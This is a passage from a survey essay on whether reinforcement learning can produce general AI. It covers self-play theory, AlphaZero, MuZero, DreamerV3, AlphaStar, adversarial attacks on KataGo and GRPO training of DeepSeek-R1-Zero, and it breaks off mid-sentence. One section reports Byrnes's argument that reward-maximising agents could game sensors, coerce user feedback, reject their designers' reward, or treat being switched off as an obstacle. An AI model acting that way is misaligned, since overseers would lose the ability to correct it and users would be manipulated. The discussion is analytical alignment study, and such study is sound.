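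The assumption about the environment is more vulnerable. In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Roitblat called the hypothesis too vague to mean much and complained that its supporters repeat it without offering specific evidence. Silver and colleagues claim that many different simple rewards would lead to similar abilities in a rich enough environment. This is stronger than the trivial claim, which they accept, that a designer can produce any particular behaviour by choosing a suitable reward. But bacteria have thrived for billions of years without planning or language in the natural world, which is as rich as environments get. The pebble collector, too, might do best by staying on one good beach. Whether an environment requires broad ability depends on which easier ways of earning reward are available, and nobody has a theory that predicts this.

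The learner may also fail to find the best behaviour. Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience it would need, and they admit that one can construct environments in which learning fails. A learner that guesses at random would need ten billion attempts on average to open a lock with ten dials of ten digits each, if it were rewarded only when every dial was right. Silver and colleagues expect real environments to be easier to learn in, because an agent can also learn by predicting its observations and by watching others. They call this a conjecture, and it needs to be tested by experiment.

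"Reward is enough" also leaves room for innate knowledge. A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn, and in an artificial agent the designers would supply such knowledge. The paper's argument is therefore compatible with Marcus's view that minds need built-in structure, and it does not imply that a system should start from scratch.

### The bitter lesson

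Sutton had already argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) that building knowledge into AI programs is usually a mistake. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, he writes, researchers built their own understanding of the problem into their programs. This helped at first, but progress leveled off, and a breakthrough eventually came from the opposite approach of putting far more computation into search and learning. He explains this pattern by the falling cost of computation. Researchers who treat computing power as fixed can improve a program only by adding knowledge, but within a few years much more power becomes available, and general methods make better use of it.

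Sutton chose his four fields because they fit the lesson, so they are weak evidence of a law. Even in those fields some built-in knowledge survived, as he notes that modern vision systems still use convolution and certain invariances, which people put in by hand. The lesson works better as a warning against building in detailed knowledge of one field than as a case against all built-in structure. Results from KataGo support this reading, since its hand-made Go features sped up training but weren't essential.

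A bigger difficulty is that these methods need more than computation. Search needs a set of possibilities to explore, and chess and Go provide one through exact rules that a computer can apply millions of times. Speech and vision systems needed large collections of recordings and images. Computation has become cheaper every year, but a clinical trial or a season's harvest takes about as long as it ever did. Where trials are the scarce resource, the lesson is no reason to expect general methods to win.

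It is also unclear whether the lesson favours reinforcement learning over language models. Predicting text is a general method that has improved greatly with more computation, so by that standard language models confirm the lesson. But Sutton also writes that we want "AI agents that can discover like we can ...", and language models contain a great deal of what people have discovered. People who cite the essay for and against language models mostly rely on different parts of it.

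### What self-play can guarantee

Self-play was AlphaGo Zero's way of turning computation into experience, and for games like Go there is a theorem behind it. In a two-player zero-sum game, let the matrix $A$ hold the first player's payoff for each pair of strategies, and let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities with which the two players choose theirs. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that

$$\max_x \min_y\; x^{\top} A\, y \;=\; \min_y \max_x\; x^{\top} A\, y \;=\; v$$

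The number $v$ is the value of the game. The equation means that the first player has a strategy that earns at least $v$ on average against every possible opponent, even one who knows the strategy in advance. In rock-paper-scissors, $v$ is 0, and playing each move a third of the time guarantees it. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium when neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In these games, each player's strategy in any equilibrium has such a guarantee, so a program that reaches equilibrium by playing itself has one even against opponents it has never played.

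The guarantee holds only at the equilibrium, which training may not reach. A rock-paper-scissors program that always learns to beat its latest version will cycle through rock, paper and scissors forever. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the players' average strategies converge if each keeps choosing the best reply to the other's past average, but no such proof covers a deep network learning Go. A network can play very well against itself and still have weaknesses that its copies never exploit.

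Outside two-player zero-sum games, reaching equilibrium guarantees little. Suppose two drivers each choose a side of the road, and both score 1 if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise. One self-play run may settle on the left and another on the right. Each program does perfectly with copies of itself, but the two crash when they meet. If both choosing the left instead scores each driver 2, self-play can still settle on the right, because a driver who switches alone gets nothing. The two-player guarantee also fails with three players, even if the total payoff is fixed, because two of them can work against the third. Vamplew and colleagues add that when players have several objectives each, an equilibrium may not exist at all.

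Conversation, negotiation and teamwork are more like driving than like Go. A program that learned to talk only with its copies could develop an efficient language that nobody else understands. Silver and colleagues prefer not to aim for equilibrium. Their agent treats everyone else as part of the environment and maximises its own reward, which can earn more than equilibrium play because the agent can exploit other players' mistakes. That is a reasonable aim, but an agent can pursue it only if the others in its environment behave like the people it will eventually meet. People are much harder to supply than copies of the agent, so this approach gives up much of what made self-play attractive.

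### How much one result can teach

Information theory puts a number on the advantage of a matched opponent. If a learner wins with probability $p$, the result of one attempt carries on average at most

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. In a game, $p$ depends on the difference in strength, and the Elo scale converts one into the other:

| Chance of winning | Elo points behind the opponent | Most a result can carry (bits) |
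|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 382 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 798 | 0.08 |
| 0.001 | 1,200 | 0.011 |

Because a program and its copy are equally strong, self-play keeps $p$ at 0.5, and each game can provide close to the full bit of information. A learner 1,200 Elo points behind a fixed opponent would need almost ninety games to get the same amount. Tasks without an opponent don't adjust to the learner's strength in this way. If a language model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of 64 attempts has about a 6% chance of containing at least one success. In the other 94% of batches, every attempt gets the same reward, so the model can't learn from differences between them.

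A game's result carries at most one bit, so the results of all 4.9 million games in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run carried at most 4.9 million bits, or only about 0.6 megabytes. The program learned as much as it did because the search also gave it a target at every position. In the previous section's worked example, where the network gave move B 30% and the search gave it 85%, the two sets of probabilities differ by a KL divergence of about 0.95 bits. The correction from that one position was therefore nearly as large as the most a whole game's result can provide, and a game has well over a hundred positions.

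The search contributes the results of computation that the network had not done before, and it can do this reliably because the simulator is exact. It adds no facts about the world, since its output follows from the rules, the network and some random noise, all of which the program already has. Without a simulator to search in, a learner with a win-or-lose reward can learn only from whether it won or lost.

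Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a similar complaint about language models in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. When a model writes a long solution, the reward for the final answer strengthens every step, including the wrong ones. Karpathy compared this to sucking supervision through a straw, and pointed out that a person would review the solution to work out which parts had helped.

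The limit applies only to rewards with two possible values. A graded score can carry more information, which may be one reason KataGo learned faster when it also predicted the final owner of each point on the board. The limit is also a good argument for starting from human data. Text supplies a target at every word, and a base model that already solves a tenth of the problems gets about forty times as much information from each attempt as one that solves a thousandth.

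### Where rewards come from outside games

A program can compute the reward in Go exactly, but for most other tasks someone has to decide what to measure. With language models, people have usually judged the output, and Silver and Sutton think this itself limits what the models can achieve. An expert who rates a cake recipe without baking it will reward only the recipes that experts already like. Silver and Sutton want "grounded" rewards, which measure what happens afterwards, such as whether the person who ate the cake enjoyed it. People can still give feedback, but they report what happened instead of predicting it.

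Silver and Sutton list dozens of possible signals, including profit, exam results, energy use and heart rate. But an agent can learn very little from some signals that are easy to find. A Spanish exam gives one score every few months. They suggest measured carbon dioxide as a reward for an agent that works on global warming, but the effect of its decisions would disappear among everything else that changes the atmosphere. Part of their answer is a world model, which learns to predict the results of actions. A health assistant could use one to predict how a gym recommendation would affect someone's sleep before making it. But the world model would still have to learn from the same slow data, and its errors would accumulate over long plans.

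They also need a way for users to choose the goal. They propose a reward function that is itself a neural network, which takes in the agent's dealings with the user and the world and puts out a single number. For a user who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user's satisfaction then adjusts the reward function, so learning happens on two levels:

$$\max_{\phi}\; F(\pi_\phi) \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_\phi = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_\phi(h_t)\Big]$$

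Here $r_\phi(h_t)$ is the reward after the history $h_t$, $\phi$ denotes the reward function's adjustable weights, $\pi_\phi$ is the policy that maximises this reward, and $F$ is the user's feedback on that policy. The agent does most of its learning on the inner problem, so a little human feedback could guide much of the agent's experience.

Steven Byrnes, who works on giving reinforcement learning agents safe motives, agrees that powerful AI will come from agents of this kind but thinks the reward scheme would fail. Byrnes (2025) writes in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that an agent rewarded for recorded steps could attach the user's tracker to a paint shaker, and that one rewarded for good feedback could force the user to give it. Byrnes pictures the reward function as a mixture of a hundred signals, with feedback setting the proportions. If every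 mixture leads to dangerous behaviour when an agent maximises it hard enough, even a clever method for choosing among them would not help.

Byrnes raises a separate problem with the agent's value estimates. An agent chooses plans by their estimated value, and in unfamiliar situations that estimate can diverge from the reward. For example, some people refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. The drug would be rewarding, but they place a low value on the plan of taking it. An agent could reject its designers' reward in the same way.

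Silver and Sutton expect people to correct a bad reward function step by step as its effects become visible, though they say that nothing guarantees perfect alignment. Byrnes accepts that this works today, when developers can see an agent misbehave, switch it off, change the reward and try again. He argues that it would stop working with an agent that plans well enough to treat being switched off as an obstacle. Vamplew and colleagues suggest tracking several rewards separately, so that overseers can see which trade-off went wrong. That would make a failure easier to diagnose, but each reward could still be wrong.

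This dispute is mainly about whether capable agents would do what people want, but bad rewards could also keep agents from becoming capable. If agents find ways to exploit every practical reward early in training, they will learn to do that instead of the task. A reader of Byrnes's essay asked whether developers would have to solve most of this problem before agents could reach extreme capabilities. Byrnes replied that he expected ordinary debugging to keep working. If he is right, imprecise rewards are a smaller obstacle to building general intelligence than to controlling it.

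In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes attributes part of the difficulty to programmers writing reward functions in code rather than ordinary language. A language model that judges the agent's work could avoid this problem, because it can apply instructions written in ordinary language. But its judgments would come largely from what people have written about good work, which brings back the limit that Silver and Sutton set out to remove.

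### Who holds which version

Silver now backs the strongest version of the claim, that experience alone is enough. By January 2026 he had left DeepMind to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, two of the company's investors, Huang and Lin, describe its planned "superlearner" as a system that will discover all knowledge through its own experience, with "No pre-training. No imitation." This goes further than Silver's paper with Sutton, which treats existing technology as a sufficient foundation and leaves room for human data. The investors add that the agent will learn in "a world built to teach it", so the plan depends on whether anyone can build such a world.

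Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, Kahn reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* (2026). Several of its leaders worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program. One of them, Junhyuk Oh, was among the first to use AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms. Kahn takes his appointment as a sign that the company will automate some of its research, which would fit Sutton's advice to build only the methods of discovery into AI systems.

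Sutton also puts experience first but disagrees about where it should come from. He has left Keen, the AI company of the games programmer John Carmack, to build a system that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses (Constantin 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). His partner at the new company, Oak Lab, is his former student Khurram Javed. In the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they defend a "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's approximations need constant updating. If they are right, whatever an agent learns in a constructed world will be incomplete, and the agent will have to keep learning after it leaves that world.

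That puts Sutton partly in the third camp, which holds that the combination needs further ideas, and he names one. Today's networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones, which Sutton considers "totally curable". He estimates that language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake".

Hassabis is harder to place. In his March 2026 essay, he describes AlphaGo's search and planning as critical for AGI, along with the world models in Gemini, DeepMind's general-purpose model, and specialised tools that a general system can call on, such as the protein-folding program AlphaFold. His test for what is still missing is whether a system can invent a game as deep as Go, since AlphaGo only found new moves in an existing game. By May he sounded closer to the second version, that human data with reinforcement learning and search will be enough.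 He said that AGI could arrive in four years or less, a forecast that Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) attributes to his growing confidence in the industry's technical direction. Gemini's design also resembles the second version, since it learns from human data and then uses techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero.

LeCun doubts that general intelligence requires much reinforcement learning. For years he has compared intelligence to a cake, where learning from unlabelled observation is most of the cake and reinforcement learning is the cherry on top. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes a system that learns a world model mostly by observation and then acts by planning inside it. The design keeps neural networks and search but uses little trial and error. If such a system became generally intelligent without any reinforcement learning, it would be a counterexample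 to the third version of the claim.

Karpathy doubts the method in its present form. In the 2025 interview he called reinforcement learning terrible but said earlier methods were much worse, and he expected AGI to take about another decade. He thought models needed better ways to review their own attempts and keep what they learn, so he belongs with those who think further ideas are needed.

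## Repeats and stress tests in games and simulators

AlphaGo Zero had an exact simulator, an exact reward, an opponent of equal strength and trials that were easy to repeat, so its success could not show which of these the method needs. Later programs used similar methods in games and simulated worlds that lacked one or more of these conditions. The additions their designers had to make are better evidence of what the method needs than another win at Go would be.

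### Chess and shogi

AlphaZero kept all four conditions and changed only the game. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) removed the parts of AlphaGo Zero that suited only Go. AlphaZero did not use the symmetry of the board, because pawns move in only one direction. It predicted the expected result instead of the chance of winning, because chess games can end in a draw. It used the same settings for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, except for the amount of exploration noise and the schedule for the size of the training steps.

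The chess version of AlphaZero started from random weights and trained for nine hours on about 5,000 TPUs. It then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. That is a lead of only about 50 Elo points, but frequent draws keep rating gaps small at this level. AlphaZero also won 91% of its games against the shogi champion Elmo and 61% against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish 60 million, yet AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

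These results answer the objection that AlphaGo Zero's network design was too specific to Go. Convolutional layers suit Go, where a stone's safety depends on its neighbours, better than chess, where a queen can cross the board in one move, but the same design worked in both games. *Learning to Play* calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a method can be both general and strong. "General" here means three board games with exact rules, and Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each.

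### MuZero's learned model

AlphaZero still needed the game's rules at every step of its search. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) replaced the rules with three functions that a neural network learns jointly.

The representation function $h$ turns recent observations, such as the last eight Go boards or the last 32 Atari screens, into a list of numbers known as a hidden state. The dynamics function $g$ takes a hidden state and a possible action, and produces the expected immediate reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function $f$ turns a hidden state into a policy and a value, as AlphaGo Zero's network did with a board:

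$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad p^k, v^k = f(s^k)$$

Suppose MuZero is choosing a move in Go. It applies $h$ once, to the real board, and $f$ then gives a probability for each move. The search picks a move to explore by nearly the same formula as AlphaGo Zero's. AlphaGo Zero would then use the rules to place the stone and remove any captured ones, but MuZero applies $g$ to the hidden state and the move to get a new hidden state, which $f$ evaluates. Each further use of $g$ looks one move deeper, and the tree contains no boards after the first position.

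Training starts from a position in a recorded game. The program encodes it with $h$, then applies $g$ five times, using the moves that the players actually made. It compares its predictions with what happened at each step:

$$l = \sum_{k=0}^{5}\left[\,l^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + l^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + l^p(\pi_{t+k}, p^k)\,\right] + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The three terms in brackets measure the errors in reward, value and policy. $u$ is the game's actual reward, and $\pi$ and $z$ mean the same as in AlphaGo Zero's loss, except that for Atari $z$ combines the next few rewards with a later value estimate.

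This loss does not require the hidden state to match the board. If a group of stones can no longer affect the outcome, the hidden state can leave it out. This eases the problem of accumulating errors, because a mistake about the next position matters only if it changes the predicted reward, value or policy.

MuZero became slightly stronger than AlphaZero in Go and matched it in chess and shogi. Its model remained useful in ten-second searches, although searches in training took about a tenth of a second. MuZero also learned 57 Atari games, most of which lack the kind of opponent that self-play provides. Its median score was about 20 times a human tester's, and it beat the best earlier method, which did no planning, on 42 of the 57 games.

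Search contributed less in Atari than in Go. Scores stopped improving at about 100 simulations, and the policy did well with only one. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect the learned model was less accurate in Atari. But search still helped during training. When they replaced MuZero's training method with Q-learning, the method behind DQN, and removed the search, the program learned *Ms. Pac-Man* more slowly and finished with a much lower score. This comparison covers only one game, but it agrees with the earlier result from Hex.

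MuZero could search without an exact simulator, but it still learned by playing the real game. The game supplied exact rewards, the legal moves at the start of each search, and as much practice as the designers wanted. On Atari, MuZero trained on 20 billion frames per game, or more than ten years of continuous play. Its learned model also predicted only one result for each action, and the method did not directly cover games with hidden information, such as poker.

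### Practice inside a world model

DreamerV3 uses a learned model to reduce the number of real trials. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which a world model compresses each observation into a short code and learns to predict the next code and reward. Unlike MuZero's model, it also has to reconstruct the original observation. The program starts from stored situations, uses the model to predict the next 16 steps, and trains its policy and value on this predicted experience. In the real environment it acts directly from the policy, without search.

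Hafner and colleagues wanted one set of settings to work everywhere. A common obstacle is that rewards differ greatly in size, so a training step that suits one game is far too large for another. Part of their solution is to make the network predict a compressed version of large numbers:

$$\mathrm{symlog}(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x|+1)$$

A reward of 1 becomes about 0.7 and a reward of 1,000 about 6.9, so the second no longer dominates the training.

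Dreamer learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings, including Atari games, 3D mazes and simulated robot control. It outperformed MuZero on Atari when both had 200 million frames per game, about 39 days of play. On ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, Dreamer only matched the best specialised method, and a program that used tree search still had the best results for learning Atari from two hours of play.

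Dreamer's best-known result is in the video game *Minecraft*, where finding a diamond requires obtaining a sequence of twelve items in a new random world each time. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, the later journal version, describes Dreamer as the first algorithm known to do this from scratch. Every agent the researchers trained found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play, whereas experienced people need about 20 minutes. As in earlier work, the researchers made blocks easier to break. Although every agent found a diamond during training, *TransDreamerV3* (2025) notes that Dreamer completes the task only occasionally.

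Hafner and colleagues also tested which training signals matter most to Dreamer's representation. They stopped either the reconstruction errors or the reward and value errors from shaping it, and performance depended mostly on reconstruction. This supports part of LeCun's view that observation supplies most of what a system learns. But Dreamer still learned its policy through reinforcement learning, and its world model learned from experience the policy collected.

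### StarCraft and Dota

In StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game, players see only the areas near their own units and have about 10<sup>26</sup> possible actions at each step. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) presents AlphaStar, which therefore acts directly from a policy network that takes in the history of the game so far. Winning still gives an exact reward, but simple self-play runs into two problems. A program that has learned to fight on the ground will lose at first if it tries aircraft, so training steers it away from them before it learns to use them. Strategies can also beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

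Vinyals and colleagues used human games to address the first problem. AlphaStar began by imitating recorded players, and its later training penalised large departures from their play. Some agents were also rewarded for following strategies from the recordings. To address the second problem, they trained a league of agents. The three main agents played more often against opponents that tended to beat them. Other agents, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the whole league.

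AlphaStar reached a rating above 99.8% of ranked players, while the version that only imitated people was above 84%. AlphaStar's higher rating came from a few dozen games with each of the three races, against people who did not know they were playing it, so they had little chance to find a weakness and exploit it repeatedly.

In a smaller experiment on one map, an agent with no human data reached an Elo rating of only 149, below the 418 of the easiest opponent built into the game. An agent that used human data in every way described above reached 1,540, and adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating to 1,824. A longer run without human data might have done better, but this is still the clearest case in which training failed from scratch and succeeded with human examples.

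OpenAI Five learned Dota 2 without human games. Two teams of five fight for about 45 minutes, and each controller makes about 20,000 decisions. A reward given only for winning would come very late, so Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also scored events such as collecting resources and characters' deaths. They subtracted the other team's reward, so one side's gain was still the other's loss. They chose these signals from their own knowledge of the game and found them important for successful training. This hand-made guidance may be why OpenAI Five could start from scratch when AlphaStar could not, though the games and programs differ in too many other ways to be sure.

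OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. Training took ten months and about 7 × 10<sup>22</sup> arithmetic operations. Even so, the program handled only 17 of the game's 117 characters and relied on hand-written rules to buy equipment.

OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions 2–0 in April 2019. The researchers then let the public try to find its weaknesses, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, but it still won 99% of the games that weren't abandoned. Twenty-nine teams beat it, in a total of 42 games.

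The table compares the conditions under which these programs learned.

| Program | Exact simulator for search | Exact reward | Matched opponent | Cheap trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MuZero | Learned model | Yes | In board games | Yes |
| DreamerV3 | Learned model, for practice | Yes | No | Yes, but often fewer |
| AlphaStar | No search | Yes | League that began with human play | Yes |
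| OpenAI Five | No search | Extra rewards added | Yes | Yes |

For each of the first three conditions, at least one of the five programs had a substitute. But all five still learned from trials that were fast, inexpensive and safe. Dreamer came closest to doing without such trials, but it still learned in software that could restart after every failure. These successes are therefore poor evidence about tasks in which each attempt is slow, expensive or dangerous.

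### A learning rule found by machine

People designed the learning rules in all these programs. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) called it an open question whether a machine could find alternatives to basic ideas such as value estimates. The project page *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), which accompanies a paper in *Nature*, describes a much larger attempt.

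Their agents produce a policy and additional predictions with no assigned meaning. A second network, the meta-network, takes in an agent's outputs and rewards and determines how the outputs should change. The meta-network starts with random weights, so its output is useless at first. The researchers use it to train many agents in different environments, measure how well the agents perform, calculate how a small change to the meta-network would have improved that performance, and make the change. After many repetitions, they freeze the meta-network and use it as a learning rule for new agents.

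The first rule, Disco57, came from 57 Atari games. *Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reports that it scored 13.86 on them, higher than earlier rules designed by people. The score is the average of the middle half of the results, on a scale where random play is 0 and a human tester is 1. Because these games shaped the rule, its performance elsewhere is better evidence of how general it is.

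Oh and colleagues used Disco57 unchanged to train agents on ProcGen and on 30 tasks in 3D environments. They then added these environments to the discovery process and obtained a second rule, Disco103. They also tested both rules on three games that had not been used to discover either one, including the dungeon game *NetHack* and the box-pushing puzzle *Sokoban*. Across the benchmarks, the rules beat or came close to the best existing methods, and more varied discovery environments produced better results.

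Finding such a rule takes a lot of computation. *GREMLIN* (2026), which tries a smaller version of the procedure, reports that discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 TPU cores. Disco57 needed about 34 billion steps of experience to reach its best form. Still, this is stronger evidence for a general method than AlphaZero, because the rule worked in environments that were not used to discover it. But an agent using the rule had to learn each new environment from the beginning.

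### Beating KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) stress-tested what KataGo had learned from self-play by training programs solely to beat it. These adversaries played against a fixed copy of KataGo. They had access to the moves its network would favour in any position, but not to the network's weights, and their tree search used the network to predict KataGo's replies.

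The adversary started with random weights, so Wang and colleagues first matched it against early versions of KataGo and raised the difficulty whenever it won often enough. One adversary learned to make KataGo pass too soon. After the researchers blocked that trick, the next one learned to lure KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then capture the whole ring.

This second adversary used less than 14% of KataGo's training computation. It won more than 97% of games when KataGo searched enough to be superhuman, and 72% even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. But it lost to human amateurs, so it was not a better Go player in general. Human experts could learn its strategy and use it without a computer, and the strategy worked against several other superhuman programs. An equilibrium strategy would have no such weakness, so KataGo's self-play had not reached equilibrium.

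*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already tried the first, which starts a small share of self-play games from positions with such rings. The resulting program no longer lost to the original adversary, but a newly trained one won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, which examined 65,536 positions per move. Another adversary exposed a different weakness, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason.

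The second defence alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender, then won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. Its win rate fell to 4% at 4,096 positions, so the defence made this attack harder. The last attacker from the nine rounds still won 42% of games at 65,536 positions.

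For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can connect distant parts of the board more directly. The new program played at about the level of top professionals, but a retrained adversary beat it in 78% of games. Convolution is therefore unlikely to be the cause of the weakness. The researchers suspect self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never reach the positions that expose its mistakes.

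They suggest training against a wider range of opponents, as AlphaStar's league did, or using methods designed to approach equilibrium. Neither has yet solved the problem in Go. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists these attacks among the known flaws of AlphaZero-style programs. Novices can easily learn to defend a ring of stones, but even after training on many examples, KataGo failed when the shape changed slightly. Its superhuman average strength therefore did not depend on having learned the general idea.

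### Losing the ability to learn

A general agent would also have to keep learning as its tasks change. Networks can become less able to learn new skills, a problem known as loss of plasticity. It differs from forgetting, in which a network loses old skills.

In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2023) trained a deep network on a long series of tasks, each of which involved telling apart two kinds of object in photos from the ImageNet collection. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a linear network's. A linear network cannot build the layered representations that make deep learning useful, so the deep network had lost most of its advantage.

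Their remedy, continual backpropagation, resets the weights of a few little-used units to random values while ordinary training continues. It preserved the network's ability to learn in their image experiments and in a preliminary reinforcement learning experiment. Researchers still disagree about why networks lose this ability. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites work that attributes the loss to units that stop responding or to changes in the curvature of the training error around the current weights, among other explanations.

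Loss of plasticity is a particular risk in reinforcement learning because an agent meets different situations as its policy changes. AlphaGo Zero still kept improving for 40 days, so the problem need not prevent superhuman skill in one fixed game. It is a greater threat to the plan Sutton and Javed favour, in which an agent keeps learning throughout its life. The success of continual backpropagation somewhat supports Sutton's optimism about a cure, but thousands of similar image tasks are a much easier test than years of varied experience.

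### One method, many specialists

AlphaZero, MuZero and Dreamer were trained with new weights for each game or task, so their results do not show that learning one game makes the next one easier. OpenAI Five offers a limited example of transfer. Dota 2 and the training software changed so often that Berner and colleagues adapted the existing network more than twenty times instead of starting again. When they added inputs or enlarged layers, they set the new weights so that the network initially behaved as before, then resumed training. This preserved its skill between versions of one game, including an update eight days before the match with the champions. Most of what the network had learned remained useful after each change, but it would not if the network moved from Dota to chess.

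Adapting to new rules is hard even within one family of tasks. *Tape* (2026) provides a benchmark for this, built on cellular automata, which are grids whose cells change according to simple rules. Gato, a DeepMind model that Hafner and colleagues discuss, performed many different tasks with one network. But it learned them by imitating expert demonstrations, so its breadth is not evidence that reinforcement learning produces general agents.

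The method is much more general than its critics could reasonably have assumed in 2017. It works with images, with hidden information and without being given the rules, and the same settings can work for more than a hundred tasks. But people still chose each environment and supplied its reward, and in StarCraft they also supplied the examples that made learning possible. The human-based definitions of AGI require one system to have all the abilities they list, so no collection of separately trained specialists would satisfy them. Hafner and colleagues propose training a single world model across many domains as a next step. Language models already have that kind of breadth before reinforcement learning starts.

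## Experiments on what reinforcement learning adds to language models

The second version of the claim, which starts from a base model, depends on whether reinforcement learning gives the model new abilities or only makes it more reliable. Researchers can test this by comparing the same model before and after reinforcement learning.

### How the training works

The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a verifier supplies the reward. A widely used algorithm for it is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model gets a problem with a known answer and writes a group of separate attempts. The verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if not, and GRPO compares each reward with the rest of the group:

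$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $G$ is the number of attempts, $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $A_i$ is its advantage, the number of standard deviations by which its reward exceeds the group's mean. Suppose 2 of 8 attempts are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one gets about −0.58. Training makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

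The weights change in the direction that increases

$$J = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\Vert\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The ratio $\rho_i$ is the probability of attempt $i$ under the updated model, divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Clipping limits how far one group can move the model. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, a correct attempt stops contributing once it has become 20% more likely. The last term, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes drift from an earlier copy of the model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

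GRPO has no search and no value network. It uses the average reward of a group of attempts in place of a value estimate, and it assigns a single advantage to each whole attempt, which is the weakness Karpathy complained about. It also has no opponent to keep the problems at the right difficulty.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how much this training could achieve without worked human solutions. In its paper *DeepSeek-R1*, the company reported applying GRPO directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, to produce DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Developers usually trained a base model on example solutions first, but DeepSeek's researchers skipped that step because they suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover. They rewarded the model only for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format.

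R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, and in each step it made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. That is about 5.3 million attempts, close to the 4.9 million games in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run. R1-Zero's average accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition with numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised this to 86.7%. Its solutions also became much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although it got no separate reward for doing so.

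R1-Zero started from a base model that had already learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. The text came from web pages and e-books and included a lot of mathematics and code. The DeepSeek researchers acknowledge that the base model had therefore seen many examples of step-by-step reasoning, and that some of the web pages contained answers from OpenAI's models. R1-Zero could learn from its first groups because its base model already got about one AIME attempt in six right. A network that picked at random from 100,000 possible tokens would write a particular five-token answer about once in 10<sup>25</sup> attempts, so practically every group would fail.

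### Giving the base model more attempts

R1-Zero's improvement could mean that reinforcement learning taught it new ways to reason, or that it learned to use more often what it could already do. To tell these apart, researchers let the base model try each problem many times. The measure is pass@k, the share of problems solved by at least one of $k$ attempts. If a model solves problem $x$ with probability $p(x)$ on each independent attempt, then

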